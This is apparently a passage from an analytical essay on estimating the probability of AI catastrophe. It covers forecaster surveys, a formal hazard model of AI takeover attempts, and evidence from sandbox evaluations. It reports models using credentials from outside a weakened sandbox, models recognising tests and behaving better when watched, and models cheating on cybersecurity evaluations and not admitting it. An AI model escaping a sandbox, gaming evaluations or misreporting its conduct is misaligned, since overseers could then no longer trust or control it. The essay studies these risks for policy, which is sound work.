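In a sequel, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

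The sceptics and the worried group both thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to arrive by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, against the worried group's 40%. The sceptics mostly expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond, and wanted strong evidence before accepting that this time would be different from the past.

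The groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring their views closer together. The best one was whether independent testers would find, by 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even that answer was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap, and most of their disagreement was about things that nobody will find out soon.

### How far a good record carries

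Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or so, such as whether a government will fall. That record shows they weigh evidence well and don't overreact to news, but it is much weaker evidence that they can tell a risk of 0.38% from one of 3%.

If there were 100 independent risks like this one, the chance that none of the disasters happened would be 68% under the superforecasters' estimate and only 5% under the experts'. The outcomes would then be good evidence of which group was right, but there is only one such risk, and nobody could score the forecasts if the disaster happened.

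Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and the superforecasters did badly on some of them. In the tournament they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. But the organisers found little connection between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and how worried they were about extinction. That the superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics is a reason to doubt their timelines, but it doesn't show that they underestimated the danger by the same factor.

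### Noah Smith's change of mind

In December 2025, Noah Smith put the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.1%. In March 2026, he raised his p(doom) to about 10%, as he told Shapira in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* The new figure covers the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. He says his earlier estimate for collapse might have been 1%, which would make the increase roughly tenfold rather than a hundredfold.

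Smith still thinks it very unlikely that a superintelligence would decide to kill everyone. He has become more worried about what he calls a genie, an extremely capable AI that has no stable goals and does what its user asks. His main fear is that a terrorist could use one to design viruses and take over automated laboratories to make them. A single virus that infected everyone and killed 90% of them would cause a collapse rather than extinction, since about 800 million people would survive, but in the scenario Smith describes on Noahpinion, the terrorist releases a hundred viruses.

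Smith also describes how AI could cause a famine. If AI writes all the software that runs farm machinery, a rogue system could switch the machines off, and by then there might be too few human programmers to repair them. He ranks this lower because several companies make capable AI and people could probably ask another system for help.

His reasons are more convincing than his number. He told Shapira that he asked several AI models, which began at about 1.5%, and "badgered" them with further arguments until they reached 10%. Someone arguing the other way might have got them down to 0.1%. He then looked at a 2023 study of forecasters, saw answers clustered around zero and around 10%, and decided that people should act as if the second group was right. That may be a sensible precaution, but it isn't an independent estimate of the risk.

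Shortly before explaining his change of mind, Smith wrote that AI would inevitably disempower humanity. He hopes for a gentle version, as in Iain M. Banks's novels, where AIs run civilisation and look after people. If any permanent loss of human control counts as doom, his p(doom) is far above 10%. He says that post was gloomy partly because he was in a bad mood over his rabbit's illness.

According to Smith, Jones has changed his mind and now expects the worst dangers of AI to arrive before its greatest benefits. That would make the gamble in Jones's models less attractive, because people would have to live through the danger before they got the benefits.

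### What the economists signed

The joint statement of July 2026 also records opinions, but only those of people who agree with it. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, its organisers were Cunningham, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal and Anton Korinek, who was on leave from his university to work at Anthropic. The signatories warn that radically more powerful AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" and much faster, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare*.

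The statement sounds very different from the survey, in which the median economist expected growth of 2.5%, but the two are compatible because the statement is about what may happen. Someone could sign it whether they give radical progress a 10% chance or a 90% chance. Acemoglu signed, although he expects AI to add very little to growth in the next few years. The number of signatures shows that many economists think the possibility deserves preparation, but not how likely they think it is.

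The critics mainly object to the call to steer the technology. Bourne's *That Economists' Statement About AI* introduces a podcast in which he and Cochrane discussed the dangers of governments "steering" something whose future is so uncertain, and whether policymakers are acting too soon. The survey partly supports them, since economists who can't agree on how rapid progress would affect growth are poorly placed to design detailed policies for it. Cochrane's demand that regulators first document a market failure is also reasonable for job losses, which governments can measure and then respond to. It would be a poor rule for extinction, because the evidence would come too late to use.

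## What a complete economic model would need

Surveys record what people expect, but they don't give a chain of causes that anyone could check. Existing models each cover part of that chain. The exchange model explains why an AI might attack, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model relates danger to technology and safety effort, and the models by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner weigh extinction against growth. A complete model would join these parts, so that someone could change an assumption about chips or laws and see how the chance of doom changed. It would need at least six pieces. Economists could write an equation for each today but could measure only some of the numbers in those equations.

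### Six pieces and their equations

Most of the model depends on how fast AI improves. Let A be the capability of the best systems and I the yearly investment in chips and researchers. A simple form is

dA/dt = k × I^α × A^φ.

Here k sets the pace and α measures how much investment matters. φ combines two opposing effects, since AI helps with research but discoveries get harder. Suppose investment is constant and A is now growing at 50% a year. If φ is 1, A keeps growing at that rate. A becomes infinite after 20 years if φ is 1.1 and after 10 years if φ is 1.2, so in practice some limit left out of the equation would have to slow the growth.

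Researchers can measure investment and test scores, then see which curve best predicts scores they held back. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. But researchers have to choose the unit for A. If every ten points on a test doubles the value of an AI's work, a score that rises by ten points every year shows linear growth in points and exponential growth in value.

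Next, the model needs q, the chance that an AI with an opportunity to gain lasting power makes a serious attempt to do so. A logistic curve would suit this:

q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where z adds up the effects of the AI's training, its task and how closely people supervise it. Developers can estimate such a curve for small misdeeds by running the same tasks many times. How small misdeeds relate to serious ones remains a judgment, and so does how far copies of an AI act alike. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 0.1% chance of making an attempt, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If they all decide alike, there is only a 0.1% chance of any attempt, but all 1,000 would make it together.

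For the chance that an attempt succeeds, s, economists could borrow a formula they use for lawsuits and wars:

s = A^a/(A^a + D^a).

D is the strength of the defences, and *a* measures how decisive an advantage is. An AI one ninth as strong as the defences would succeed 10% of the time if *a* is 1, but only 0.14% of the time if *a* is 3. Companies can estimate *a* for attacks on their own systems by paying people to attack them and counting the successes. Nobody can run such tests for a takeover of the world, so the value of *a* in that case would be a guess.

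Defences also change as people react to warnings. If W is the harm that people notice and L is the delay before they act, then

dD/dt = b × W(t − L) − d × D,

where b is the strength of the response and d is the rate at which old defences stop working. Past incidents can show how long companies take to fix a flaw and how long governments take to pass a law. But different actors would need different values of b. After several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported it while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Nobody can measure W in advance either. An AI that hid its abilities would produce no warnings at all.

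These pieces combine into a hazard rate. If n is the number of opportunities a year and c is the chance that people regain control after an initial defeat, then, as long as the result is small,

m = n × q × s × (1 − c).

The trend of m matters as well as its level, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If m starts at 1% and falls by 5% a year, humanity has about an 82% chance of never suffering doom. The formula covers only deliberate attempts, so a gradual loss of control would need a second term. Modellers would also have to judge whether the list of routes is complete.

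Finally, the model needs a value for each outcome. Jones's utility curve is one possible form, and what people pay for safety helps to set its height, but it doesn't help much with outcomes nobody has experienced. Suppose AI has a 65% chance of leading to a good future, which scores 100, a 5% chance of causing extinction, which scores zero, and a 30% chance of leaving people comfortable but permanently powerless. If powerlessness scores 20, AI's average score is 71. If it scores 90, the average is 92. Someone who scores a future without AI at 80 would reject AI in the first case and accept it in the second.

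### The calibration problem

Growiec and Prettner call calibrating p(doom) a "daunting" task because history contains no close precedent. Their examples also show that readers can't infer the component probabilities from p(doom) alone. If all four probabilities are 50%, p(doom) is 19%. If transformative AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30% chance of taking over, p(doom) can be 20%. If it is certain to arrive and 80% likely to take over, but usually has good goals that people can correct, p(doom) is 15%. Although these totals are similar, the chance of doom after a takeover is 75% in the first case, 65% in the second and 19% in the third.

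The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't settle how large the hazard is. Even with a constant hazard of 1% a year, ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% likely. The hazard could also stay close to zero until the attackers acquire a new ability, as in Byrnes's example of the sloths. A modeller therefore has to estimate each component of the hazard separately, using AI systems weaker than those that could cause a catastrophe, and then extrapolate.

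### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

The first piece has the best data. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal records, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed. Part of the evidence is an index of test scores. According to The Indian Express, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

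That interval doesn't account for every source of uncertainty. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump lowers the acceleration to about 1.4. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Both would exaggerate the speed-up. METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

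Less direct measures are harder to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate from an eightfold rise in code how much faster research had become. The answer depends on how easily code can replace other work, the same σ that growth economists disagree about. If researchers had spent half their time on other tasks, and research needed code and those tasks in fixed proportions, then even if coding became effortless, the amount of code worth writing could only double. An eightfold rise would mean that the proportions aren't fixed or that much of the extra code adds little.

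Even a perfect measurement of how fast AI is progressing would mostly help predict dates. Suppose the hazard is zero until AI reaches some dangerous level, which was four years away at the old rate of progress. The table shows the chance of doom within ten years for two invented hazard rates after that point.

| Yearly hazard at the dangerous level | Old rate of progress | 1.4 times as fast | 1.9 times as fast |
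|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 26% | 31% | 33% |

The choice of hazard matters far more than the choice between Ord's figure and METR's, and neither figure provides any information about the hazard. Speed could raise the hazard if it left less time to test each model, but the size of that effect is a separate question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches separate conclusions about speed and hazard. It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's warning threshold for faster research.

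### What the sandbox tests measure

Evidence on the second piece comes from tests of AI systems in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials, such as passwords, from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

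With so many scenarios, chance can't explain the fall. The newest of the three models is the most capable and misbehaved least, which is good news and also helps with the choice of equation. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, but it found no link between cheating and capability, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The institute thinks training matters more. An economic model in which danger simply rises with A would miss this.

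The 3.1% still isn't a hazard rate, or even a value for q. Anthropic built the scenarios to tempt its models, and ordinary work seldom tempts them. In monitored use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses), and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. The model's rate in the sandbox was much higher, at 21%, although the two figures count different things. A rate of 0.01% could still mean many incidents, since a billion completions would include 100,000 of them.

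Suppose AI systems meet a million real opportunities like those in the sandbox each year and misuse 3.1% of them, causing 31,000 incidents. If one in a million of these incidents is a serious bid for power, with a 1% chance of permanent success, the hazard is about 0.03% a year. If one in 10,000 is serious and the chance of success is 10%, the hazard is about 27% a year. Both fit the measured rate. If nothing else changed, the fall from 39% to 3.1% would make either hazard about thirteen times smaller, so the tests are more useful for tracking changes in the hazard than for estimating its level.

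Even the change is uncertain, because the newest models suspect tests more often. Let w be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, and suppose it always behaves well when it does. Its rate in the other scenarios is then

measured rate/(1 − w).

If w is 50%, the 3.1% becomes 6.2%, and if w is 90%, it becomes 31%. Suspicion could explain the whole fall from 39% if Mythos 5 never suspected a test and Mythos 5.2 suspected one 92% of the time.

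An earlier experiment suggests that suspicion explains only part of such improvements. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Misbehaviour rose in some cases, but the model still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. Counting the suspicions a model voices won't give the value of w, because the model may not voice them all. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

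Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the new models as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees about misalignment, but says the company's assessments of whether a model has crossed a risk threshold are "a function of vibes". Experts can make sound judgments from the data behind these ratings, but they can't calculate the ratings from it.

### Epidemics, the climate and nuclear war

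People who ask for a proper model of AI doom usually have epidemiology or climate science in mind. In the simplest epidemic model, if I is the number of infected people and S is the share of the population who could still catch the disease,

dI/dt = (β × S − γ) × I.

β measures how quickly people infect each other and γ how quickly they recover. Epidemiologists can estimate both from a few weeks of cases and check the forecast a few weeks later. Their weak point is how people respond. In March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody changed their behaviour, but people did. If each case infects 2.5 others, one case leads to about 9,500 new ones in the tenth round of infection. If caution cuts the 2.5 to 0.9, it leads to fewer than one. So even the field that Cowen held up as an example has to guess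 at something like b.

Climate-economy models combine good physics with much weaker economics. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck called the standard models "close to useless" for analysing policy. Modellers choose the discount rate, which hugely affects the results, and have little basis for the equation that turns warming into economic damage. Suppose two equations both predict a loss of 2% of output at 3°C of warming, but damage grows with the square of temperature in the first and the sixth power in the second. With a common way of keeping losses below 100%, the first predicts a loss of about 7.5% at 6°C and the second about 57%. Economists can't tell which is right from data on a cooler world. Pindyck's main complaint was that such models give a false impression of knowledge and precision.

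Pindyck's criticism applies more strongly to AI, which has no equivalent of the physics in climate models. It applies less to Jones, who says his annual risks are made up, than it would to a complete model with six fitted equations and a p(doom) given to two decimal places. But Pindyck could find the guesses in climate models only because their equations were public, as was the case with *AI 2027*.

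Nuclear war is the closest comparison, because nobody can measure its yearly chance either. The 81 years without one since 1945 rule out a constant risk above about 3.6% a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. That leaves a range from almost no risk to one that would make a war about 97% likely within a century. Pindyck thought climate economists should learn from the Cold War analysts, who had no reliable data or model for the likelihood of war. They worked with a range of plausible outcomes, which helped them judge what arms control was worth.

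### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Some economists have argued that a small chance of catastrophe should dominate policy even if nobody can measure that chance. The best-known argument for this is Martin Weitzman's dismal theorem, published in 2009 with climate change in mind. It concerns fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets more extreme.

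An example shows how this can make the expected loss infinite. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that halves consumption at least once, and each further halving is half as likely as the last. The chance of exactly n halvings is 1%/2^n. With risk aversion, θ, at 2, n halvings cost 2^n − 1 units of utility, where one unit is worth a year's consumption at today's value. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives

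1% × (1 − 1/2^n).

This term is close to 1% for every large n, and n has no limit, so the total is infinite. If each further halving were a third as likely as the last, the total would be only 3% of a year's consumption. The chance of ten or more halvings is 0.002% in the first case and 0.00005% in the second, and no realistic amount of data could tell the two cases apart.

In Weitzman's own version, people have to use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes vary. Because they don't know the spread, they assign extreme outcomes a higher probability than they would on a bell curve with a known spread. The standard utility formula then puts no limit on what people should give up today to secure a little more consumption in the future.

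Most replies dispute the infinite loss. Consumption can't halve for ever, because people die first. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, six halvings leave $625. If nothing can be worse than that, the expected loss in the example falls from infinity to 6%, and if the limit is twelve halvings, it falls to 12%. Weitzman accepted that the result depends heavily on this limit. Pindyck showed that if the value of an extra dollar is capped, thin tails can sometimes justify more spending than fat ones. William Nordhaus, who built the most influential climate-economy model, argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions, and that the same reasoning would require unlimited spending against other remote dangers, such as asteroids. An infinite expected loss also gives no basis for choosing between policies if it stays infinite under all of them.

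Jones avoids the problem of infinite losses by treating extinction as the loss of a future with a finite value, and so do Growiec and Prettner. A tiny p(doom) then justifies only a limited sacrifice, and someone who wants a larger one has to argue that p(doom) is not tiny. The loss can still become infinite if a planner doesn't discount the future and puts no limit on how many people might live in it.

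### Using a model with pieces missing

An incomplete model can still help people find what they disagree about. Suppose one forecaster puts the hazard at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. They agree on the number of opportunities, but the first thinks attempts are twice as likely, success five times as likely, and failure to recover ten times as likely. Multiplied together, these factors explain the whole hundredfold gap. In logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, 15% of the disagreement is about attempts, 35% about success and 50% about recovery. Better sandbox tests could remove at most the twofold disagreement about attempts, so these forecasters should focus more on whether people could regain control.

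METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a risk assessment of a whole company that evaluators could repeat periodically. Repeated assessments could lead both forecasters to raise or lower their estimates together, even if they never agreed on how high the risk is.

A model can also reveal inconsistent beliefs. A hazard of 1% a year for the rest of the century implies a 52% chance of doom by 2100, so someone who expects that hazard can't also put the chance at 10%. Someone who expects as little extra growth as Cowen does can't use that growth to justify taking a large risk of extinction.

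Finally, a government can compare policies without settling on one value of p. The next table uses invented numbers for three policies. Safety research removes 10% of the risk but loses 0.02% of the future's value, a short delay removes 30% but loses 1%, and a long halt removes 60% but loses 6%. The entries show each policy's net gain as a percentage of the future's value.

| Chance of doom without the policy | Safety research | Short delay | Long halt |
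|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.01 | −0.97 | −5.94 |
| 1% | 0.08 | −0.70 | −5.40 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 1.98 | 5.00 | 6.00 |

Safety research is the best choice when p is between 0.2% and about 5%, the delay when p is between 5% and 17%, and the halt above that. A minister who thinks p could be anywhere from 1% to 20% might look for the policy that falls least far short of the best available result in its worst case. That policy is the delay, whose largest shortfall, or regret, is 1 point, compared with about 4 for research alone and 5.5 for the halt.

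Widening the range to include much higher values of p would favour the halt. The ranking also depends on how much risk each policy removes, which is as uncertain as p. If the delay removed 3% of the risk instead of 30%, it would be worse than safety research at every value of p.
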